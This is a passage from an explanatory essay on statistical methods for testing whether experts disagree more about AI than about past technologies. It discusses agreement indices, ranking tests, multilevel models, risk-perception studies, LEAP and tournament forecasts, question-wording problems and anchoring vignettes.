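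Brown and Hauenstein developed a_wg to adjust for the limits of the scale. It compares the variance with the highest variance possible at the technology's mean. If H and L are the highest and lowest levels, then

highest variance = [(H + L)M − M² − HL] × k/(k − 1), and

a_wg = 1 − 2s² / (highest variance).

The value is 1 if all coders agree, 0 if the variance is half of the maximum, and −1 if it equals the maximum. The invented scores give these results:

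| Technology | Mean | Variance | Highest variance by the formula | a_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.20 | 0.90 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.58 (unreliable) |
| Printing press | 3.2 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.92 |
| Genetic engineering | 3.2 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.92 |
| Public-key encryption | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.58 (unreliable) |
| AI | 3.8 | 1.7 | 4.20 | 0.19 |

Electricity and AI are equally far from the middle of the scale, so both have the same room to vary. The ends of the scale therefore can't explain why coders disagree more about AI than about electricity.

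The figures for nuclear weapons and encryption are misleading. Four of the five coders gave the same score and the fifth was one level away, yet the value is 0.58, which suggests considerable disagreement. The formula assumes that at least one coder could be at each end of the scale, which is impossible when the mean is extreme. On a five-level scale, a_wg requires at least four coders, and with five coders it is interpretable only for means between 1.8 and 4.2. O'Neill points out that it may also be more sensitive to chance than other measures because it depends on the mean as well as the variance.

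When many technologies score near the ends of the scale, it is safer to compare AI with past technologies that have similar mean scores. The designer can also ask coders to record their estimate, such as a percentage of development cost, next to the level they choose. The analyst can then compare the spread of the estimates, which are not capped at level 5.

### Testing whether AI stands out

In the invented table, AI's variance is 8.5 times that of the past technologies. An F-test, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, can compare the two variances. If coders really disagreed equally about all six technologies, a ratio this large would occur less than once in 2,000 tries.

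This evidence is weaker than it looks because the F-test treats the past technologies as if they were all equally contested. Coders may disagree more about genetic engineering than about the printing press. With enough coders, an F-test could also show that genetic engineering was significantly more contested than the other past technologies, but that wouldn't show it was unlike anything before it. To show that AI is exceptional, the analyst has to compare disagreement about AI with how much disagreement normally varies from one technology to another.

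A simple way to do this is to rank the technologies by variance. AI ranks first of six. If AI were just another technology from the same population, each of the six would be equally likely to come first, so AI would do so by chance one time in six. That is far too often to count as good evidence. With n past technologies, the probability is

p = 1/(n + 1).

If AI ranks first in disagreement, the result reaches the conventional 0.05 threshold only if the table includes at least nineteen past technologies. If one past technology is more contested than AI, the table needs thirty-nine, because the chance that AI would rank first or second is 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of past technologies. The table also needs thirty-nine if the analyst would have reported unusually low disagreement about AI as a finding too.

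Fifty coders would measure each variance much more precisely than five, but AI would still have the largest of the six variances by chance one time in six. Once the panel is reasonably large, a study testing for excess disagreement should therefore spend any extra money on adding technologies. This is expensive because every coder has to score each new technology on every attribute.

More coders do help by making each variance more precise. With only five, a truly contested technology may not rank first. The usual formula, which assumes a bell curve, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 14 for AI's variance of 1.7. The formula is only a rough guide here, because a variance of 14 is impossible on a five-level scale. A past technology with a true variance of 0.5 could quite easily show a higher variance than AI in one exercise.

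The ranking doesn't show how far AI is above the next technology. AI would come first with a variance of 1.7 whether the next technology had 1.6 or 0.2, so the analyst should report the gap as well as the rank. The test also assumes that the designer's choice of past technologies didn't make AI likely to come first. If all nineteen are old inventions that historians have studied for decades, AI may come first only because it is recent.

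### Combining several attributes

Attributes are rarely independent, so the probability that AI would rank first on all of them by chance usually can't be found by multiplying the probabilities for each one. If AI ranked first of six on each of ten attributes, for example, multiplying would give (1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 60 million, which would be correct only if the attributes were independent.

For *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) asked 131 residents of Norwich, England, to rate thirteen risks on nine characteristics, using five-point scales. The average scores for unfairness and involuntariness correlated at 0.96, so the two scales measured nearly the same thing. Three factors accounted for 92% of the variance in the average scores. The researchers warn that a factor analysis of only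 thirteen risks is unreliable, but the nine characteristics clearly didn't provide nine separate pieces of information.

There is good reason to expect coders' disagreements on different attributes to be correlated, although correlations between average scores don't show directly whether they are. A coder who thinks of AI as a file containing a trained model may score it high on ease of copying and ease of theft, and low on ease of government control. Another who thinks of AI as a network of data centres may give the opposite scores. The analyst would see three disagreements, all caused by one difference in how the coders understood "AI".

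If the ten attributes were perfectly correlated, the probability that AI ranks first on all of them by chance would still be one in six. The simplest solution is to average each technology's variances across attributes and rank the technologies once. The averages will be less noisy than single-attribute variances, but the analyst still needs nineteen past technologies for first place to give a p-value of 0.05. Reporting only the attribute on which AI ranks highest would be worse, because AI's chance of coming first on at least one attribute by luck rises with the number of attributes.

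One version of r_wg combines several attributes, but it suits this purpose poorly because it rises with the number of attributes. If the variance of coders' scores for AI were 1.7 on each of ten attributes, r_wg would be 0.15 for each attribute but 0.64 for all ten combined, so coders who scored almost at random would seem to agree fairly well.

### A multilevel model

A more flexible approach is a multilevel model, which estimates how contested each technology is and how much technologies differ in this respect, all at the same time. For coder i, technology j and attribute a, the score is the same sum as before, of the technology's level t, the coder's leniency c and a remainder e:

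xᵢⱼₐ = tⱼₐ + cᵢₐ + eᵢⱼₐ.

In an ordinary model, e has the same standard deviation everywhere. Here it has a different one, σ, for each technology and attribute:

ln σⱼₐ = gₐ + hⱼ.

The term g is high for an attribute if coders disagree when scoring most technologies on it, and h is high for a technology if coders disagree about its scores on most attributes. The values of h for past technologies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The analyst estimates h for AI separately and checks how far it lies above the mean of that curve.

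Suppose the standard deviation of experts' scores is typically 0.5 for past technologies and 1.3 for AI. If about two-thirds of past technologies have standard deviations between 0.34 and 0.75, then τ is 0.4 and AI is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Only about 1% of technologies would be at least as contested as AI. If two-thirds have standard deviations between 0.22 and 1.11, then τ is 0.8, AI is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and about 12% of technologies would be at least as contested. The scores for AI are the same in both cases, so whether they are surprising depends on how much the level of disagreement varies among past technologies.

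The model improves on ranking by separating leniency from disagreement, using every attribute, and handling missing scores. It also pulls extreme estimates towards the average when they rest on few scores, so one unusual coder is less likely to make a past technology look highly contested. An analyst can adapt it to the limits of the scale by treating each score as a coarse measure of an underlying opinion. But if everyone chooses level 5, no model can recover how much their opinions differ beyond that level.

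The model must also allow a coder's remaining differences, e, to be correlated across attributes of the same technology. Otherwise, it would count the dispute about files and data centres as several independent ones and overstate the evidence.

A multilevel model doesn't solve the problem of having few technologies. With only five, the estimate of τ depends heavily on what the analyst assumed in advance. The probability for AI can be much lower than the one in six from ranking, but only because the analyst has assumed that the bell curve also describes technologies more contested than any in the table.

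### Why published averages can't answer the question

Psychologists have published average ratings for dozens of technologies, but these can't replace a new exercise because an average doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. In the study by Marris and colleagues, for example, accidents in the home had an average score of 3.0 for involuntariness, but 41 of the 131 people gave a score of 1 or 2 and 38 gave a 4 or 5.

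Marris and colleagues also recorded where people agreed. Their standard for a near-consensus was lenient: fewer than 15% of people had to choose the two levels at either end, so scores divided evenly between 3, 4 and 5 would have passed. Even so, people often did not reach it. They were most divided over food colourings, genetic engineering, mugging and car driving. Cars were a century old and familiar, so people can evidently disagree widely about established technologies too. The participants were members of the public rather than experts, and many found some of the questions hard to interpret.

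Averages can also make the relationships between attributes look much stronger than they are among individuals. In the Norwich study, the correlation between average unfairness and average unacceptability across the thirteen risks was 0.78. Among individuals, the two ratings were significantly correlated for only four of the thirteen risks. Together, the nine characteristics explained between 6% (for war) and 41% (for food colourings) of the variation in people's ratings of how risky something was. The most they explained under any definition of risk was 50%, for ratings of how unacceptable damage to the ozone layer was.

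Studies of averages report much higher figures. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) reviews research in which a few underlying factors explained 76% to 79% of the variance in average riskiness in two studies by Slovic and his colleagues, and about 96% in a study of ecological risks. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg estimates that this approach explains only around 20% of the variance in raw data. He later argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that repeating the high figures doesn't validate them, because nearly all the studies used the same misleading method.

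An example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose people's scores on two attributes reflect the same real differences between technologies, with a variance of 1, plus unrelated personal errors, also with a variance of 1. For individuals, the correlation between the two attributes across technologies is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. In the averages of 100 people, the errors almost cancel out and the correlation is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. The averages describe the technologies well but contain almost none of the personal differences, which are half of the variance in individual scores.

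Willis and colleagues argue that critics such as Sjöberg have confused two differences between the studies with high figures and those with low ones. The studies with high figures averaged people's ratings and compared different hazards. Most of those with low figures used individual ratings and also compared different people's ratings of the same hazard. Willis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kraus and Slovic that changed only whether ratings were averaged. Its seven attributes explained a median of 94% of the variance between hazards when the researchers used averages, and 69% when they analysed each of the 96 participants separately. The attributes therefore explained much more of the variation in individuals' ratings of different hazards than a figure of 20% suggests. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues,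 2007) tested the two changes separately in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced the figures by a similar amount.

This is a good defence of using averages to describe how technologies differ, but it doesn't help someone studying excess disagreement, who has to compare different people's scores for the same technology. Averaging removes the variation between those scores. Marris and colleagues suggested multilevel modelling to study individuals and averages together, and Langford and colleagues later applied it to the Norwich data.

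Published standard deviations are useful if they describe the spread of people's scores for each technology. Some papers instead report the standard deviation of the technologies' average scores, which measures differences between technologies rather than disagreement between people. The original data, with every person's score for every technology, are the most useful. An analyst can use them to calculate the variance for each technology, check whether people split into opposing groups, and adjust for the limited room scores have to vary near the ends of the scale.

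## What existing ratings show about disagreement on AI

Nobody appears to have published a study in which the same experts scored both AI and past technologies on several attributes, with agreement reported for each technology. Researchers have collected many ratings of AI, but some studies cover only AI, some report only averages, and many collect forecasts of outcomes rather than scores of attributes.

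Disagreement about AI's future is only indirect evidence about how reliably experts would score its attributes. A score describes the technology at a stated date, for example how much it costs to copy a trained model. Two experts could give AI identical scores on every attribute and still make very different forecasts of the share of work hours it will assist in 2030, because one expects companies to reorganise quickly and the other doesn't.

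### AI on the Technological Richter Scale

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to asking experts to compare AI with named past technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed the panel roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

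One LEAP question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the American writer and statistician Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a multiple of the impact below it. The question described six levels:

| Level | Description | Examples in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: successful and important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
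| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Video cassette recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century: broadly disrupts society | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
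| 10 | Epoch-defining event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

Panellists gave the probability that AI's net impact on society would be at each level by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked in the summer of 2025 and repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table shows average probabilities from Murphy and colleagues and from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Some cells are the difference between two published figures.

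| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 21% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 9 or 10 | 22% | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

In 2025, experts gave a 16% probability to level 6 or below and 21% to level 7. In 2026, they gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore think the most likely single outcome is an impact like that of electricity or the car, but they give the levels above it the same total probability.

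These averages don't show how much the experts disagree. Suppose every expert on one panel gives a 30% probability to level 7, 40% to level 8 and 30% to level 9. On another panel, 30% of the experts are certain of level 7, 40% of level 8 and 30% of level 9. Both panels have the same average probabilities, but only the experts on the second disagree with each other.

Each person's modal answer, the level they consider most likely, is more informative. All the experts on the first invented panel would name level 8, compared with 40% on the second. Among the real experts who answered in both years, the share naming level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters also moved toward level 8. Their most common answer was level 7 in 2025, chosen by 38%, and level 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%.

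In 2026, 47% of these experts still considered some other level most likely. The chance that two experts picked at random named the same level was between about 33% and 50%, depending on how the 47% divided among the other five levels. The experts have probably moved closer together since 2025, but they are still far from consensus. Modal answers also don't show how confident each expert is, since someone who gives level 8 a probability of 35% counts the same as someone who gives it 95%.

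The institute also compared each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person gave them. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

Individual forecasts often changed more than the means suggest. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. These are substantial revisions, since one level is the distance between social media and electricity, but they largely cancel out in the mean. Some participants had presumably learned something from nine months of AI news. Others may have been inconsistent, as the Duke researchers were when they rated the same research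 idea twice. The figures don't show which revisions had which cause.

### Why the scale doesn't compare AI with electricity

LEAP's panellists placed only AI on the scale. The institute had already set the levels for electricity and social media, so LEAP couldn't measure disagreement about them. Given the choice, some experts might well have put social media at level 6 or electricity at level 9. Without their scores for those two technologies, nobody can say whether the spread of opinion about AI is unusually wide.

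The examples are open to dispute. The Industrial Revolution and the rise of humans aren't single technologies. Murphy and colleagues also mention the printing press as an example of level 9 when they summarise the results, although the question that panellists saw didn't include it. If two experts both expect AI to match the printing press, but one puts the press at level 8 and the other at level 9, the first will seem to expect less of AI even though they have the same view of it.

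The institute could ask the same panellists to place twenty past technologies on the scale, but the comparison still wouldn't be fair, because they would be judging electricity's impact in hindsight while forecasting AI's. It would be better to ask about AI's impact so far and to score each past technology at a similar stage, using only what people knew then.

Some evidence suggests that people would also disagree about AI's impact so far. In the written reasons that Murphy and colleagues summarise, many of those who expected a high level by 2040 argued that AI had already reached level 7, and some thought advanced economies had reached level 8. Those who expected a low level often put current AI at about 5 or 6, and one called it "an extension of the Internet". These scores of AI's current impact differ by up to three levels. However, the summary doesn't give the number of people who held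 each view, and participants volunteered the scores while explaining a forecast, whereas a proper exercise would ask everyone for them.

Experts also use the scale to give one overall judgement of impact. Two experts might both choose level 8 even though one expects AI to spread to nearly every workplace and the other expects it to transform only science and warfare. A forecaster looking for AI's closest precedents would need separate scores for breadth of use, speed of adoption and the other attributes that matter to the prediction.

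LEAP won't score this question for accuracy because the institute regards the answer as inherently subjective, so it offered prizes for thoughtful reasons instead. Most of LEAP's other questions will have checkable answers, although critics have disputed how the institute described its question about the speed of AI progress.

### How much of the variation lies between experts

On many of its other questions, LEAP asks each expert for a range as well as a best guess. The expert gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, meaning values that the outcome has a one-in-four and a three-in-four chance of falling below. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then pool the distributions. They can then divide the variance of the pooled distribution into two parts:

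total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts.

Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variance. The other 49% is within experts, reflecting how unsure each person is of the answer.

The forecasts for work illustrate the calculation. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave best guesses of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 22², or 484. Differences between experts account for 47% of this variance, or 227, which is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 15 points. The other 53% is the spread within each expert's own forecast, equivalent to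 about 16 points.

The 51% figure can't show that disagreement about AI is unusually deep, because all the questions concern AI and there is no figure for anything else to compare it with. It is also a share of the variance, so it doesn't measure how much experts disagree. Suppose a 1995 panel's forecasts of internet use had a variance of 25 between experts and 25 within them, and a panel's forecasts of AI use today had variances of 225 and 225. The between-expert share is 50% in both cases, but the standard deviation between experts is 5 points for the internet and 15 for AI. An analyst looking for excess disagreement needs the between-expert variance itself.

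The amount of disagreement also depends on how far ahead experts forecast. For the same question about work hours, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. The between-expert share of the variance rose from 35% to 47% between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts. Disagreement between experts therefore grew from about 3 points to about 15, although the technology and the quantity stayed the same. A comparison between AI and another technology would have to use the same horizon for both. This isn't possible with today's experts for past technologies, because they can look up outcomes such as how many homes had electricity in 1930.

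The share also varies across questions. When experts forecast the percentage of sales of newly approved drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI, differences between experts accounted for 59% of the variation for 2027 and 2030, and 52% for 2040. For the percentage of ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, the share was 47% for both 2027 and 2030.

The same formula gives a rough upper limit for disagreement on the Technological Richter Scale. The experts' average probabilities in 2026, combined with the mean level of 8.06 among those who answered twice, imply a total standard deviation of about 1.15 levels. Disagreement between the experts' expected levels can't exceed that, and is probably well below it, since some of the total must come from each person's own uncertainty. This helps describe AI forecasts, but there is no corresponding figure for electricity.

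In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same broad field, and a study that recruits only computer scientists will probably still find disagreement about AI.

Who agrees to take part could still affect how much a panel disagrees. Murphy and colleagues report that 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for these imbalances made little difference to the overall results.

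LEAP's method would also improve a table of attribute scores. If a coder gives AI a 3 for ease of government control, the analyst can't tell whether the coder is confident or guessing. Asking for a range as well as a score would show whether two coders who chose 2 and 4 hold incompatible views or are both unsure and would accept a 3.

### AI among 1,004 sources of risk

Some datasets include ratings of both AI and older technologies on the same attributes. In one of the largest, the Basel Risk Norms, people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, nuclear energy and vaccination. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) used nine scales covering the same characteristics as Fischhoff's 1978 study, such as dread, newness and whether the risk is voluntary. Participants also rated how risky each source was overall.

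These scores rate attributes, so they are closer to what is needed for a technology table than LEAP's forecasts are. But the research concerns how people perceive risk, not what experts know about each technology, and the paper's main results use averages. Hussain and colleagues show that average scores on the nine scales predict 82% of the variance in average perceived risk. A computer model built from text and people's word associations predicted 79%. Neither result shows whether people disagree more about AI than about vaccination.

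An analyst who had every person's ratings could rank AI, nuclear energy, vaccination and the other items by the variance of their ratings. The large number of items would help greatly. If 200 of the other items were past technologies, AI would only have to be among the ten with the highest variance to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The analyst would have to check which participants rated which sources. Rating all 1,004 sources on ten scales would take more than 50 hours at the pace of participants in the replication of Fischhoff's study, so different participants almost certainly rated different sources. If the researchers assigned sources at random, this would add noise without favouring either AI or the older technologies. If participants could choose or skip sources, the people who rated AI might differ from those who rated vaccination.

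Another problem is that most of the items were single words, with no description of what they covered. One scale used the question "Is death from this risk immediate or delayed?" For nuclear energy, people might think of an explosion or of cancer caused by radiation. For AI, they would first have to imagine how it might kill anyone. Someone thinking of a self-driving car would answer "immediate", while someone thinking of worse medical care might answer "delayed". Wide disagreement about AI on this scale could come from the question being vague, as it did with the question about copying.

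Hussain and colleagues describe their data as the most reliable set of risk ratings to date, but this doesn't show that people agreed about AI. Ratings averaged over many people can be reliable even when individual raters often disagree with each other.

### Ratings that cover only AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positively they felt about it. Only the likelihood ratings are forecasts. The others resemble attribute scores, but they describe imagined developments rather than present-day AI.

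Experts rated the AI scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about AI. The two groups judged some scenarios similarly, including medical diagnosis by AI and criminals using AI, but differed more over AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario's overall value.

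The public and experts have differed over other technologies too, so their disagreement about AI doesn't show that AI is without precedent. Brauner and colleagues cite an earlier study of nanotechnology in which 375 lay people saw greater risks than 46 experts did, and research that found marked differences over nuclear waste. For hurricanes and cyclones, by contrast, the public and experts often agree fairly closely. These studies used different questions and scales, so the size of the gap for AI can't be compared with that for nanotechnology.

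A gap between groups also doesn't show how much individual experts disagree. Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, so an average of about 25 experts and 235 members of the public judged each one. With that many ratings, an analyst could estimate the spread of expert opinion on each scenario with moderate precision. These estimates could help identify the AI topics on which experts are most divided, but they couldn't be used to compare AI with electricity or nuclear power.

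*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar limitation. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks. MIT's *Delphi findings* shows the full distribution of their severity ratings for each risk, so readers can see whether the experts clustered around one level or split into groups. Published tables of technology ratings should also show the full distribution.

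The experts answered over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which participants normally see a summary of the panel's answers before responding again. Only the first-round answers could show how reliable the ratings are, because later answers, like scores given after a discussion, may be influenced by what the other experts said.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments didn't change course. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that risks at that level would be treated as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison is a reasonable comment on how strictly governments regulate those industries, but the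 panel rated only AI risks, so its ratings don't show whether experts would have agreed more closely about a reactor or an airliner.

### AI, nuclear and biological risks in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast several threats to humanity, including AI and older dangers, and spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The "specialists" are the experts on the risk in question, and the ratio is their median divided by the superforecasters' median.

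| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
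| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |

For catastrophe, the ratio between the groups was largest for AI. For extinction, the ratio for AI was about the same as for nuclear weapons and far below that for engineered pathogens. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI in both cases. Someone could therefore choose figures to argue either that AI divides people more than older dangers do or that it doesn't.

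Ratios suit small probabilities because the difference between 0.01% and 1% matters even though it is less than one percentage point. But ratios are unstable near zero. If the median superforecaster had put extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.05% instead of 0.01%, the ratio would have fallen from 100 to 20, while the difference in percentage points would hardly have changed.

The specialists were also different people for each risk. AI specialists may have been more worried than nuclear specialists because AI is more dangerous, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters provide a cleaner comparison because the same group forecast all three dangers, but their medians don't show how much forecasts varied within the group.

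The tournament is now mainly of historical interest because AI and opinions about it have changed a lot since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy in September 2025, but nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, so the gap doesn't show which group was wrong.

On one question in more recent LEAP forecasts, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, reversing the earlier gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This doesn't mean that the two groups have resolved their earlier disagreement, since the event is far smaller than the catastrophes in the tournament and the panels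 are different.

In the same LEAP survey, each person estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause, using the tournament's threshold of killing 10% of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

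Comparing two answers from the same person is a good method because it controls for some people giving higher probabilities to everything. But "any cause" includes AI, so disagreement about AI also affects the total. To find out whether experts disagree more about AI than about nuclear war or pandemics, the institute would need to ask about each danger separately and report the spread of individual answers as well as the median.

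## Finding out why coders disagree about AI

Coders may score AI differently because they hold different opinions about it, have different systems in mind, or interpret the question or the scale differently. An analyst can't tell which from the scores alone, but can test each explanation by changing one thing, having the coders score again, and checking whether their scores move closer together. Only disagreement that remains after these tests could be a sign of AI's novelty.

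Every change should apply to the past technologies too. Clarifying only the AI column would give coders extra help with AI and could hide a real difference in disagreement. People also change their scores for no particular reason, as the Duke researchers found when they had experts rate the same idea twice. With a large panel, the analyst can allow for this by giving only half the coders the clarification. If AI's variance falls from 1.7 to 0.9 in that half and from 1.7 to 1.5 in the other, the clarification probably explains about 0.6 of the 0.8 fall. A panel of five is too small to split, so the analyst has to rely more on the coders' written reasons.

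### Different systems and years

Even when each column has a description, coders may read the description loosely. To check, the analyst can ask them to write down which system and date they had in mind. Suppose they are scoring how much skilled work a technology can do without supervision. One coder remembers a free chatbot from 2023 and gives AI a 2, while another thinks of a programming tool released last month and gives it a 4. The analyst then names one system and one date and asks both to score again. If both now choose 4, their first scores differed because they were scoring different systems.

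This problem alone can create excess disagreement about AI. AI changes a great deal in three years, so a coder whose impression of it is three years out of date can score it differently from everyone else. A coder whose impression of the electricity grid is equally old will still score it much as everyone else does.

### Different readings of the question

Researchers can also ask coders to restate the question in their own words before answering it. A dispute about one of LEAP's questions shows how much this can reveal. LEAP's panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

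Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal then showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that people could interpret the question in several ways. The table adapts titotal's example. It assumes an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and doesn't fully trust the panel to recognise it.

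| What the expert thinks the question is | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The expert's own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not: 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", on average? | 80% of the panel if progress is rapid, 20% if not: 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 20 | 34% |
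| What share of the panel is most likely to choose "rapid"? | Progress probably won't be rapid | 20% |

Four people with identical beliefs could therefore give answers 16 points apart. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said publicly that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the respondents' beliefs can't be recovered from their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The researchers defended the format because it will let them score the forecasts in 2030, whereas nobody could objectively score an opinion about whether progress had been rapid. They also argued that the error did not greatly affect their main findings, which seems fair, since this was one of 18 questions. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and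 then asking separately what the panel will say. Asking coders to restate the question in a pilot would probably have exposed the problem.

Another check is to give each half of a panel a different wording of the same question. Bouchard points to a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median date for human-level AI by 69 years. One of LEAP's researchers replied that the two words don't clearly mean the same thing. That ambiguity is a reason for a designer to test both words. If a small change in wording changes the scores for AI but not for the telephone, the question is probably less clear for AI.

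### Different uses of the scale

Two coders can agree about a technology and still score it differently because they disagree about what counts as a 4. Researchers can detect this by having every coder score the same short descriptions of invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. Because the coders all read the same descriptions, consistent differences in their scores mostly reflect how they use the scale.

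King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method with an example in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

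Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting clean drinking water, which they all lacked. These ranged from Alison, who with her neighbours was about to vote out their representative over the issue, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people, the order of the countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

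The same method works for technologies. Suppose the attribute is how easily a national government could stop people using a technology, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Coders score AI and three invented technologies:

- **Home recipe:** anyone can make it at home from ordinary goods.
- **Registered product:** about forty companies sell it to registered buyers, but some buyers resell it.
- **Two factories:** only two plants can make it, and both need a government licence.

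| Coder | Home recipe | Registered product | Two factories | AI | Where AI falls | Recoded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between registered product and two factories | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between registered product and two factories | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Between home recipe and registered product | 3 |

The recoded score gives AI's position among the invented technologies. It is 1 if AI is below all of them, 2 if it ties with the lowest, 3 if it falls between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7. Coder A's original score is one point away from both of the others, but on the recoded scores A and B agree about AI, and only C considers it harder to control than the registered product. The analyst would recode the past technologies the same way and then compare disagreement again.

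The method assumes that coders use the scale in the same way for the invented technologies as for the real ones. This assumption would fail if a machine-learning researcher held AI to a stricter standard. The method also assumes that coders understand each description in the same way, apart from random differences. Ties and inconsistent rankings provide less information because they leave the real technology's position uncertain.

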